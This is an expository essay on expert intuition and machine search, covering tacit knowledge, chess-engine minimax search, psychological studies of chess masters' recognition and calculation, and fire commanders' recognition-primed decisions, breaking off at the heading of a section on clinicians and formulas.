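# Expert intuition and machine search in judging complex situations

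## What intuition and search are

Expert intuition is an experienced person's capacity to judge a complex situation quickly and well without being able to say how. Search means working out, step by step, what follows from each option before choosing. People use both. Chess programs began with search, and for about a decade the strongest game-playing programs have combined it with quick judgements learned through training. Experts and machines now judge the same chess positions, X-rays and proofs, and when they disagree, somebody has to decide which judgement to act on.

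A small chess ending shows the problem. One side has a king and a queen, the other a king and a rook. A grandmaster needs no calculation to judge this: the queen wins. Textbook authors treat the ending as elementary and give it a few pages. A computer can get at the answer differently. With only four pieces on the board, a program can work through every possible position and store the result of perfect play for each. The computer scientist P. J. Jansen compared grandmasters with such a table, in research that Gobet (1997), in *Can Deep Blue make us happy?*, describes. The grandmasters' errors made the win take, on average, four times as long as the best line of play. Under the rules a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so in many cases they would have let the win slip. Textbook authors, who could move the pieces about and had no clock running, still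 took about twice as long as necessary. (Against human defenders grandmasters do win sooner, because the defenders err about as often.)

Here the experts judged the outcome correctly but played badly. In the queen and g-pawn against queen ending, they also got the principle wrong. Theoreticians taught that the defending king belongs far from the pawn, but exhaustive computation has shown that it does not.

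With four pieces, an expert can easily tell whether their own judgement or the machine's is better, because the table is complete and anyone can play against it. Hardly any situation that matters has a complete table, so the comparison is usually harder.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of it. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) points out that a cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or a quite mistaken one, and still ride perfectly well. His later phrase, "we can know more than we can tell", is now the usual summary.

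The formula rests on a claim about attention. A person can know a thing by attending to it, or by relying on it while attending to something else. We rely on the features of a face to recognise whose it is, and a doctor relies on the signs of a disease to recognise the disease. Polanyi held that nobody can attend to a thing and rely on it in this way at the same moment. A batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball, and anyone who says "table" twenty times while attending to the lips and tongue finds that the word loses its meaning. An expert has a similar problem when a colleague asks for the grounds of her judgment, because she has to inspect particulars that helped her only while she was attending to something else. Polanyi still thought that taking a skill apart could improve it, provided the learner puts it together again afterwards.

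Polanyi also cited some laboratory evidence. Experimenters showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked to identify those syllables, they named the wrong ones. Polanyi conceded that such studies cover only a small part of the subject. Still, they show that a person's judgement can be right even when her sincere explanation of it is wrong.

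Intuition is a judgement that comes quickly, from recognition, without steps the person can report. It draws on tacit knowledge but is narrower. Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge explains why an expert who cannot give reasons may still know her subject, but it offers no way to distinguish her from a confident person who lacks that knowledge.

### Simon and the Dreyfus brothers

Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who helped to found artificial intelligence, thought intuition was simply recognition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, which contains the answer. Most people recognize a friend without being able to list the features they rely on, and nobody finds that puzzling. In Simon's theory, each unit of knowledge is an if-then pair that links a pattern to an action. Gobet and Chassy give a chess example in *Expertise and Intuition*: if there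 is a certain pawn structure on the king's side, consider an attack that sacrifices a bishop. The player once worked out such answers slowly and now retrieves them from memory. On this view, experts have the same narrow attention and small short-term memory as beginners, but they have stored many more patterns.

A theory of this kind can run as a program, which is much of its appeal. Gobet and Jansen built one, CHUMP, that learned from master games to link patterns of pieces with moves. When the patterns in a position suggested different moves, the program in effect took a vote among them. It could play by recognition alone, but it played poorly because it never looked ahead. Gobet and Chassy point out that the move that comes to mind is often good in similar positions but may not be the best in this one.

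The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued with Simon about artificial intelligence for decades. They agreed with him that intuition is fast, takes long practice and begins in perception, but denied that it consists of rules, however many. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) describes a path from novice to expert, which *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) restates. The novice applies rules to features that anyone can pick out. In chess, one such rule is to exchange whenever the pieces captured are worth more than the pieces lost. The advanced beginner starts to notice things that have no exact definition, such as a weakened king's side. The competent player chooses a plan, which determines what to ignore. The proficient player sees immediately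 what matters but still has to work out what to do about it. The expert sees both together, as when a driver who enters a bend too fast lifts his foot off the accelerator without deciding to.

On this account, an expert normally "does not calculate". In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) keep this claim but stress that it applies when things are going normally, in which case experts do what normally works. They also allow that experts may deliberate about their perspective on a situation, and they distinguish this deliberation from the beginner's calculating.

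The brothers' best argument against Simon is that a chess position contains many familiar patterns, each suggesting something, and recognition alone can't choose among them. An expert seems to respond to the position as a whole. CHUMP's vote is a kind of answer, but not a very convincing one, because CHUMP played poorly.

Gobet and Chassy, in turn, object to the brothers' model on several grounds, though Gobet worked with Simon and so is not neutral. They argue that the evidence for distinct stages is thin, and that experts in physics think about problems more abstractly than novices do, while the model predicts the reverse. They also note that the brothers had held that programs relying on search and rules of thumb could not reach expert level in games like chess, which IBM's Deep Blue disproved when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That last objection seems to me beyond dispute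 as far as machines go, but human experts may well work as the brothers describe even though a machine can win by other means.

The disagreement matters to anyone who wants reasons from an expert. If Simon is right, an investigator could in principle recover the cues, write them down and test them. If the Dreyfuses are right, an expert pressed for her rules will report the ones she learned as a beginner, which she did not use. The two camps nearly agree, though, on where intuition is weak. A move that is "often good in similar positions" and an action that "normally works" both depend on the present case resembling earlier ones, so intuition can mislead when a situation only looks familiar.

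### Search, evaluation and a small tree

When chess players search in their heads, they call it reading or calculation. An engine, a program that plays or analyses chess or Go, searches on a larger scale. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, set out the basic method. The program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on to some depth. Where it stops, it applies a formula, f(P), to each position P. This step, called evaluation, estimates how good the position is without looking further ahead. Then the program works backwards. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so each of the program's moves is worth only the minimum value among the replies to it. The program plays the move with the highest minimum, which is why the procedure is called minimax.

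In an example chess position, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation counts only pieces, using the usual values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The score is White's total minus Black's, and it is 0 before White moves.

| White's move | Score at first sight | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
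| A: takes a knight | +3 | +3 | +2 | −6 | −6 |
| B: takes a pawn | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: a quiet move | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The novice's rule picks A, which wins a knight for nothing. But Black left the knight there on purpose. The white piece that captures it was guarding White's queen, Black takes the queen, and the score is 3 − 9 = −6. Two of Black's three replies would have left White ahead, which is no comfort, since Black does the choosing. In symbols:

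max { min(3, 2, −6), min(1, 1, 0), min(0, 0, −1) } = max { −6, 0, −1 } = 0

White should play B.

Now suppose that taking the queen lets White checkmate on the next move. Black will then leave the queen alone and choose reply 2, which keeps White's lead down to 2 points. A is now worth +2 instead of −6, more than B or C, so a program that stops at Black's reply rejects the best move, repeating the novice's mistake one step later. Shannon saw the danger of scoring a position partway through a series of captures. He contrasted type A programs, which examine every move to a fixed depth, with type B programs, which drop unpromising moves and follow forceful lines further. However deep a program goes, it still has to judge the last positions without searching further.

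The tree of possible moves grows too fast for a program to search to the end of the game and skip the judging. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, and a Go position about 250. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, a set of lecture slides by Hsu (2013), gives Shannon's figure for chess as about 30, so that one move by each side already gives about 1,000 possibilities. With b moves at each turn, looking d turns ahead means examining b^d positions. Five moves by each side, or ten turns, lead to 35^10, or about 3 × 10^15, positions in chess and 250^10, or about 10^24, in Go. At a billion positions a second, searching the chess tree would take about a month and searching the Go tree about 30 million years.

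Programs can skip much of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program in the example has already scored B at 0. When it turns to A and finds the reply that wins the queen, it can drop A at once, because no other reply can raise A's minimum above −6. This is alpha-beta pruning, still a standard technique according to *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*. If the program looks at the best moves first, the number of positions it must examine falls to roughly twice the square root of the full count. The search would then take a tenth of a second for the chess tree above and about half an hour for the Go tree. But a chess game of forty moves a side has some 10^123 continuations, and even the square root of that is far too many to search. The queen-and-rook ending has so few pieces, though, that a program can work it out completely.

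So everyone who searches also evaluates, including the chess master who reads three lines ahead and stops at "White is better there." Shannon's evaluation was a formula that a person could read. The strongest recent engines take theirs from neural networks trained on games, and many use Monte Carlo tree search.

That change bears on an old exchange between Polanyi and Simon, which Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) retell in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. Polanyi had argued that nobody could pursue a problem without some tacit foreknowledge of its solution, because otherwise they would not recognise the solution when they found it. Simon replied in 1976 that it is enough to have a generator that produces candidates, guided by rules of thumb that can be stated, and a test that recognises a solution. Chuma and colleagues think later programs have borne out Simon's claim about generators and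 tests but not his claim about rules, because the strongest programs are guided by learned valuations that no one can put into words. They also promote their own memory design, but this observation does not depend on it. An engine may therefore give an expert a recommendation without reasons, much as another expert might offer a hunch.

### What an expert can go on

An expert who could not have worked out a recommendation herself still has three possible grounds for accepting or rejecting it: its source's track record, reasons she can follow, and a check of the result.

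The record is how often the source has been right before. In December 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a match to the program Deep Fritz by 4 to 2. Gobet and Chassy report that grandmasters commenting on the last game thought some of the program's manoeuvres primitive and naive. The manoeuvres turned out to have deep strategic consequences, and the program won. It was already leading the match 3 to 2, so the commentators had some reason to doubt their first impression. But a record is an average over past cases, and relying on it means assuming that the new case is like the old ones. Relying on intuition requires the same assumption.

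Reasons let the expert examine the case at hand. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can follow the reason "If you take the knight, you lose your queen", find fault with it and remember it for the next game, but a bare score of −6 gives them no such reason. However, people in the shock experiment sincerely gave reasons that did not match what they were responding to. A plausible explanation from a colleague or a machine may also have little to do with how they reached the answer.

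Someone who can check a result directly doesn't need to trust its source. A player can verify a claimed checkmate by going through every reply, whoever found it. But a player can test the claim that White stands slightly better only by searching further or playing on, and winning one game is weak evidence that any single move in it was good. A successful check also doesn't bring understanding. Chuma and colleagues point out that a formally verified proof can be a result that no one yet understands.

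Experts can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is accepting a machine's answer when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's answer even though it is more accurate than one's own. Chess masters, fire commanders, Go professionals, doctors and mathematicians have very different records, reasons and checks available to them, and their cases can be compared on these three points.

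## How chess masters see and calculate

Much of what psychologists know about expert intuition comes from chess, partly because a chess player's skill has a number. The Elo rating is a scale of playing strength on which the gap between two players predicts their results. A player who stands d points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points a game, counting a draw as half a point. That comes to 0.5 between equals and 0.76 for a player who is 200 points ahead. Psychologists usually call a player with 2000 points or more an expert. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, had 2859 in November 2022. A researcher who suspects that some ability makes a master can therefore measure it in players of different strengths and see whether it rises with their ratings.

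### De Groot's players think aloud

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose book on chess thinking came out in 1946, gave players a position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. He found no reliable difference between grandmasters and lesser experts in how far ahead they calculated, as Burns (2025) recounts in *Expert Intuition under Time Pressure*. People at the time had believed that masters win mainly because they calculate further ahead. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the best players also did not consider many more moves. But they came to the good moves much earlier. In de Groot's view, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

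To test whether stronger chess players differ from weaker ones in the first seconds of looking at a position, de Groot showed four players, from beginner to grandmaster, sixteen positions for between 2 and 15 seconds each. The players described what they had noticed and then rebuilt the position from memory. The stronger players did this faster and more accurately. They also spoke of groups of pieces that belong together in play, such as a castled king with its pawns or a pair of doubled rooks. Three or four such groups covered a whole position.

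Thinking aloud reveals a player's calculation better than their recognition, which leaves no steps to report. De Groot's first study, which used this method, could therefore suggest that grandmasters' skill did not come from searching deeper, but it left open where the skill did come from. Later studies corrected the result on depth, finding that stronger players do search slightly deeper on average, though not more widely.

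### Chunks and templates

Herbert Simon and the psychologist William Chase used the memory test in 1973 with one master, one advanced player and one beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and rebuilt it on an empty board, with further five-second looks until every piece was right. After the first look at a position from a real game, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the advanced player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three players placed only a few correctly, and the master had no advantage. A generally better memory would have helped him with the random arrangements too, so his advantage was specific to positions like those in real games.

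In a second task, the players copied a position from one board to another and could glance at the original as often as they liked. Chase and Simon assumed that pieces a player put down within about two seconds of each other belonged to one group in memory, which they called a chunk, and that a longer pause or a new glance marked the start of another. Short-term memory holds about seven items for any player, but a master's items are chunks, and seven chunks of two or three pieces each are enough for sixteen pieces.

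The theory Chase and Simon drew from this put numbers to Simon's idea that intuition is recognition. Learning a chunk takes about eight seconds, and a computer simulation suggested that a master needs about 50,000 chunks, with a plausible range of 10,000 to 100,000. When a master imagines playing a move that a chunk suggests, he pictures the new position and recognises chunks there too, which suggest the next move. In this theory, masters still search, and recognition guides where they search.

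The psychologist Dennis Holding attacked the theory in a 1985 book and a 1992 article. Gobet and Simon (1998) answered him point by point in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* and made two concessions, one of them about the size of chunks. Chase and Simon had found at most six or seven pieces in a chunk, which seems too few for a player to recognize what kind of game he is in. The chunks were small partly because players' hands can pick up only so many pieces at once. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer screen for *Expert Chess Memory*, the chunks of masters and grandmasters contained as many as seventeen pieces on average.

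The other concession was about how quickly players can store a position in memory. In experiments by other psychologists, players who did a different task between seeing a position and rebuilding it forgot very little. They could not have been holding the position only in short-term memory, because the task would have wiped it. But at eight seconds a chunk, they did not have time to learn it as something new.

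Gobet and Simon addressed both problems with the template, a larger structure that develops from a chunk a player meets often enough. A template has a fixed core and open slots. After a familiar opening, for example, the pawns and the castled king might form the core, while the slots record where a certain bishop or rook stands. The player fills the slots quickly because the rest is already in long-term memory. According to Gobet's 1997 paper *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, templates also help with search by letting a player think from one type of position to another, as well as from move to move, and restore details that have faded from the mind's eye.

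Gobet built this into a program called SEARCH. When he gave it 150,000 chunks, roughly as many as a grandmaster has, templates generated 62 percent of the moves it considered, chunks 23 percent and general rules of thumb 15 percent. Gobet designed the program to work by recognition, so these percentages describe the program rather than human players.

Later experiments with more players found that masters remember random positions slightly better than weaker players do. Holding took this as evidence against the theory, but Gobet and Simon showed that the theory predicts it. A random position contains a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and a player who knows more groups will recognize more of them.

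The memory experiments measure how well players remember a position, which is different from how well they play it. The dissertation *Knowledge structures and decision making in chess* reports an experiment in which players saw positions for five seconds and either recalled them or chose a move first and recalled them afterwards. The structure of what they recalled differed substantially between the two conditions. Recall tests may therefore misrepresent the knowledge players use to choose a move.

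### Judging a position after five seconds

A more direct test is to ask players who stands better. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, put this question to 63 players, including eight rated above 2700, a level only 39 people in the world had then reached. The players saw each of 56 positions from recent professional games for five seconds, then rated it on the seven-step scale that chess books use, from a decisive advantage for Black (−3) through equality (0) to a decisive advantage for White (+3). The engine Fritz 12 supplied the reference answers, and a player's error was the number of steps between their answer and Fritz's.

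| Group | Elo rating | Players | Mean error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 2000–2199 | 14 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 2200–2399 | 15 | 1.52 |
| International players | 2400–2599 | 17 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 2600 and above | 17 | 1.17 |

Better players judged better, and they took no longer to answer. The errors themselves are large, though. The experimenters had chosen eight positions for each step of the scale, so anyone who answered "equal" every time would have had a mean error of (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 7, or 1.71. Candidate masters, who are very strong players by ordinary standards, were barely better than that. The world-class players cut the error by about a third. Chassy and colleagues fitted a line to the results,

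error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × Elo,

and worked out that a player would need a rating of 4366 to make no errors at all, some 1,500 points above Carlsen.

All groups did worst on positions where one side was clearly winning. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts have little reason to study hopeless positions, since players resign them. The result could also arise because people who are unsure choose something near the middle of a scale, so their errors are largest when the correct answer is near either end.

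The experiment also bears on Simon's old dispute with the Dreyfus brothers, who held that an expert sees the whole situation at once. According to the template theory, experts need time to assemble the whole view, and filling in a template takes about a quarter of a second, so crowded boards should be harder. The mean error was indeed higher for positions with about 25 pieces (1.50) than for positions with about 16 (1.31). This favours the template theory only slightly, because a crowded board also holds more tactical possibilities that a first glance can't settle.

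Five seconds is too short to work through a checklist, since, as Chassy and colleagues point out, even counting the pieces would take longer. None of the positions contained a check or a threat of mate, but players may still have had time for a quick look at one capture and the recapture. In *Chess and the conscious mind*, the philosopher Montero (2019) argues from two small studies and players' own reports that people deliberate consciously even in games where each side has one minute for all its moves.

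### Is the first idea the best one?

A chess player has to choose a move as well as judge who is ahead. Psychologists of decision-making use the term Take-the-First for the habit of choosing the first option that comes to mind. This habit should work well for anyone who recalls good options before bad ones.

*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) tested 34 chess players, most of them at a European university championship in Budapest. Each player had 15 seconds to write down the best move in a position, another 45 seconds to add other candidates, and then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, using the engine Stockfish 12, scored every move from 1 (a losing blunder) to 5 (the best move). Across all players, the first choices averaged 3.05 and the final choices 3.36. The ten masters, rated 2400 or higher, did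 not measurably improve with the extra time, and their first candidate was better than their second and third. Lower-rated players did improve, and the order in which they thought of moves had no clear relation to the moves' quality.

The evidence for this result is thin. The study included only ten masters and used four positions, two tactical and two strategic. The difference between masters and other players in how much they gained from more time fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Fifteen seconds is also long enough for a master to calculate a short line, so the "intuitive" choice may already include some search. The masters also listed slightly more candidate moves than the others, contrary to the idea that experts need only a few options.

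In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure online with the same four positions and 92 weaker players from the German Chess Association's mailing list. These players chose the first move they thought of only 37.3 percent of the time. Their first ideas were not reliably better than their later ones, which agrees with what Medvegy and colleagues found below master level.

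Raab and colleagues also conclude that the quick choices were no worse than the considered ones, but their own figures don't fit this conclusion well. On the grandmasters' scale, the quick moves averaged 2.32 and the moves made without time pressure averaged 2.93, twice the gain in the earlier study. Stockfish's scores for the moves also rose by about half a pawn. These figures suggest that ordinary club players should distrust their first idea and take time to think. The advice may be different for grandmasters, but the evidence for that comes from those ten masters.

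### Taking the time away

Researchers can also isolate recognition by having people play real games with too little time to calculate much. In a 1988 study, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall found that masters' moves were about as good at five seconds per move as at two minutes, while much weaker players' moves got worse. However, two grandmasters had scored the moves by eye, and their scores did not distinguish the masters from the weaker players even in normal games, so the scoring could easily have been too coarse to show a decline in the masters' play.

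As world champion, Garry Kasparov played matches against whole national teams, facing four to eight strong opponents at once. If a player normally has three minutes for a move, playing on six boards leaves about half a minute for each. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon reported that Kasparov was only slightly weaker in these matches than in tournaments, and concluded that chess skill depends mostly on recognition. Gobet later added four more matches and reported a median performance rating of 2682, but the middle half of the results spanned about 200 points. That much scatter makes it hard to say how much strength Kasparov lost, and half a minute is still enough time to calculate, particularly for Kasparov.

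The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst thought this kind of evidence was too loose. They compared rapid games from six years of a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played at under 30 seconds a move, with slow games between the same players at about three minutes a move. They used a strong chess engine to count blunders, generally defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the engine's choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones. In blindfold games, which they played at about the rapid speed without seeing the position, they made 7.63, not reliably more than in ordinary rapid games.

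Chabris and Hearst called the effect of speed substantial. In a 2003 reply, Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players had lost more than five-sixths of their thinking time, and their blunders rose by 36.5 percent. He argued that blunders should have risen more if calculation were the key to the players' strength.

That argument is weaker than it looks because extra time adds little depth to a search. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, a program that examines them all loses only about half a turn of depth when its time falls to a sixth, since the square root of 35 is about 6. A player who relied on calculation alone might therefore get only a little worse with less time. Gobet makes a better point about the measurement. An engine that counts blunders picks up gross tactical mistakes, but top players lose more games through an accumulation of small errors.

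In bullet chess, the extreme case, each player has one minute for the whole game, or about 1.2 seconds a move. Burns compared 200 games from the 2023 Bullet Chess Championship with 200 from that year's world championship in rapid chess, where each player has 15 minutes. Play in the rapid games was significantly more accurate, as measured by the engine Stockfish 16.1. So even very strong players do worse when they rely on fast recognition alone than when they also have some time to think. However, the samples came from different events, and bullet players spend part of each 1.2 seconds physically making the move.

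### The case for calculation

Holding's theory was that chess skill consists of search, evaluation and general knowledge, and that Chase and Simon were wrong about the importance of patterns. He pointed out that most of the chunks they found consisted of pawns, and that pawn formations suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon, defending their own theory, answered that players constantly take cues from pawns, such as when they put a knight in front of an isolated pawn. Holding also thought that players reason in words more than the theory allowed, but experiments contradicted him. Keeping a player's visual and spatial memory busy impairs chess thinking, but having the player repeat words does not.

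His best evidence was an experiment that he and Robert Reynolds published in 1982. They showed random positions for a few seconds to players ranging from novice to expert. As Chase and Simon had found, how much the players remembered was unrelated to their ratings. But when the same players searched for the best move in those positions, the stronger ones did better, even though there seemed to be nothing to recognise.

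Gobet and Simon replied that a memory test covers only the starting position. After two or three imagined moves, even a random position may contain familiar groups of pieces, and a stronger player will recognise more of them. This is a fair answer, but if recognition operates at every step of a calculation, then good calculation counts as evidence for recognition, and it becomes hard to imagine a result that would count against it. Holding's theory, by contrast, made search central but did not explain how a master, who can examine very few positions, picks the right ones.

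There is also evidence that patterns guide the choice of moves, sometimes away from the quickest win. The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave players problems that had both a short, unusual checkmate and a longer, familiar one. The players tended to choose the longer one, although pure calculation would have found the shorter mate first.

*The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) examines what deliberation adds to a player's first idea. Players had five minutes for each tactical problem, and the researchers compared the first move each player mentioned with the one he finally chose. The stronger group, with an average rating of 2194, already had better first moves than the weaker group. But on complex problems both groups improved their choice by thinking longer, so the experts still needed to calculate.

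This design tests calculation more clearly than most because it allows each player's final choice to be compared with the first move he proposed. But players usually spend a couple of minutes getting their bearings before they propose anything (3.1 minutes on average in de Groot's sample), so the first move may already be the product of some search. If it is, the comparison understates what calculation contributes. The study also had no group as strong as the masters in Budapest, who did not improve with more time, so both findings can be right. The dissertation on knowledge structures, however, found that the expert advantage in choosing moves stayed about the same whether players had five seconds or longer, with no general tendency for time to matter less to stronger players.

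Strong players use the time they get. Chassy and colleagues cite an analysis of games with five minutes a side, in which the better players searched more than the weaker ones and sometimes spent over a minute and a half on a single move. Players also seem to spend more time where thinking is more useful. *Science of Chess* describes how Russek and colleagues (2025) estimated the value of thinking in online games. They had Stockfish choose one move after looking a single turn ahead and another after looking fifteen turns ahead, then measured how much better the second move was. People spent more time on positions where this difference was larger. To do that, a player has to sense that a position is worth calculating before calculating it, and that sense most likely comes from recognition.

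### How much of skill is recognition?

Several of these researchers express their results as a share of variation. Chassy and colleagues report that skill accounted for 44 percent of the variation in their players' errors, which is the square of the 0.664 correlation between rating and error. A player's rating therefore predicts a good deal about how well he judges positions at a glance, but the figure does not mean that chess skill is 44 percent intuition and 56 percent calculation. The corresponding figures for chosen moves come from Moxley and colleagues and from an earlier experiment of Gobet's.

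| What the researchers measured | Variation it shares with rating |
|---|---|
| Judgement after a five-second look (Chassy and colleagues) | 44% |
| First move mentioned (Moxley and colleagues) | 7.8% |
| Move chosen after deliberation (Moxley and colleagues) | 15.2% |
| Move chosen after deliberation (Gobet, 1998) | 29.2% |

The share is higher for a five-second glance than for a move chosen after minutes of thought largely because of how the two were measured. It doesn't show that the glance matters more to skill, since the move is what wins the game. A correlation is higher when the players differ more in strength and when each of them faces more problems, which averages out luck. Chassy and colleagues had 56 positions and a very wide range of experts. When they sorted the same answers by how quickly players gave them, each batch contained fewer answers, and the share fell to between 15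 and 19 percent for answers given within four seconds, which is about what Moxley and colleagues found for moves.

The comparison is safer within a single study. In the experiment by Moxley and colleagues, rating accounted for about twice as much of the variation in the quality of final moves as it did for first moves, so deliberation made the difference between stronger and weaker players more visible. But even this result does not separate skill into intuition and calculation, because the final choice built on the first idea, and the calculation in between started from moves that came to mind and stopped at positions the player judged by eye.

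Chabris and Hearst concluded that the question of which process dominates could not be resolved for now and was perhaps fruitless. Gobet disagreed, and thought that better models and finer measures of search could separate the two. Twenty years later, researchers still can't say what percentage of skill comes from each process, but the evidence supports a rougher division. Stronger players are already ahead within five seconds, before anyone can calculate much, and this is the most reliably measured part of their advantage. Calculation then improves most players' moves, and at Monaco the grandmasters made about a quarter fewer blunders in slow games than in rapid ones. It is still unclear whether calculation improves a master's move when the first idea is already good.

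## Fire commanders, clinicians and the conditions for trusting intuition

Fire officers and clinical psychologists have no equivalent of a chess rating to show how good they are, and for decades two schools of psychologists disagreed about how far to trust professionals like them. The naturalistic decision making school studies experienced people at work and mostly admires them. The heuristics and biases school tests people's judgements against statistical formulas and the laws of probability, and mostly finds errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, the sceptic, and Gary Klein, the admirer, compared the two views. They expected to disagree, but after several years of work they found they agreed on most points.

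### What fire officers remember deciding

In 1985 Klein's research company interviewed fire officers for the US Army, which wanted to build decision aids for its own staff. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) covers interviews with 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience and a minimum of 12. Each officer told the whole story of an incident that had been hard to command before the interviewers asked any questions. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and asked what the officer had seen at each point, what else he could have done and why he hadn't. Each interview took about two hours. The 32 incidents (29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak) contained 156 decision points, or moments when more than one course of action was open.

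The fire commanders hardly ever saw themselves as choosing between options. The researchers had guessed that commanders in a hurry would compare only two, and had thought even that a radical idea. To establish that there had been an alternative, the interviewers often had to suggest one or ask what a foolish novice might have done.

| How the officer decided | Oil pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
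|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and acted | 10 | 117 | 127 (81%) |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 (12%) |
| Had to invent an option | 4 | 7 | 11 (7%) |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

By the officers' estimates, 78 percent of the decisions took less than a minute.

The pumping station fire is separate in the table because none of the local officers had seen anything like it. An oil tank ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, and crews from six small towns had to work together with no clear commander. "Our heads were like stone," one officer recalled. They spent the third day just planning. The fire burned for a week before they contained it with help from consultants, who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do. The local officers compared options at more than a third of their decision points, against 7 percent in the other incidents.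 Some of the difference may be because they decided in groups, but it also suggests that commanders deliberate when they don't recognise the situation.

### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his co-authors built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In the model, the commander first recognises the situation as a familiar kind. Recognising it gives him a sense of which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what action is typical. If there is time, he imagines carrying out that action. If he foresees no problem, he orders it. If he sees a snag, he adjusts the action, and if he can't fix it, he moves on to the next most typical one, without ever comparing two options side by side. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) adds that a failed mental run-through may also send the decision-maker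 back to reassess the situation.

Herbert Simon had already called it "satisficing" to take a good enough option rather than look for the best. This is risky if the options come in random order, but Klein and his co-authors argue that experience brings up a workable option early. Running through that option is itself a very narrow search, which follows one line of action and ignores the alternatives. De Groot had seen his chess players do much the same with a favourite move.

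One of the rescues illustrates the model. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down from the metal supports of a sign, while two of the crew held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected the harness. He then considered a strap, another standard device, but it had the same fault, and he couldn't think of a simple enough way to use it differently. Less than a minute after arriving, he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It goes on from behind and has only one buckle.

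The rescue still nearly failed. Ladder belts are made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realised he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had not thought of it because firefighters no longer regard rope as a main rescue tool. Anyone who takes the first workable option will miss a better one that comes to mind later or not at all, and a quick mental run-through can overlook a detail such as the size of a belt.

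Experts can also act on a failure to recognize a situation. Another officer led his men into a burning house and turned a hose on what seemed to be the seat of the fire. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the house was growing very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they had in the house fires he knew.

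### How far to believe the interviews

People often misreport why they did something, as the subjects in Polanyi's shock experiment did, and these officers were describing split-second decisions from memory. Eleven of the 32 incidents were at least three years old. An officer who considered an alternative for two seconds and dropped it could easily have forgotten it. The researchers did not formally check whether two people would code an interview the same way or judge whether the decisions were correct. They presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses and said they had no "firm evidence" for the model.

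The interviewers looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and chose another description only when they found none. They also asked about difficult incidents, in which commanders should have compared options more often than usual. Both choices would tend to raise the number of comparisons, so the low number is fairly convincing evidence that commanders rarely compare options in any way they notice, but it doesn't show how good their decisions were.

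Interviews can also recover some of what experts can't say unprompted. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study in which Crandall and Getchell-Reiter worked with nurses in intensive care for newborns who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but by going through particular cases, the researchers identified a set of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, and new nurses now learn them in training. This favours Simon over the Dreyfus brothers, since at least some of the cues behind the nurses' intuition could be written down. Measuring the nurses' accuracy, though, would also require counting their false alarms.

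### Clinicians against formulas

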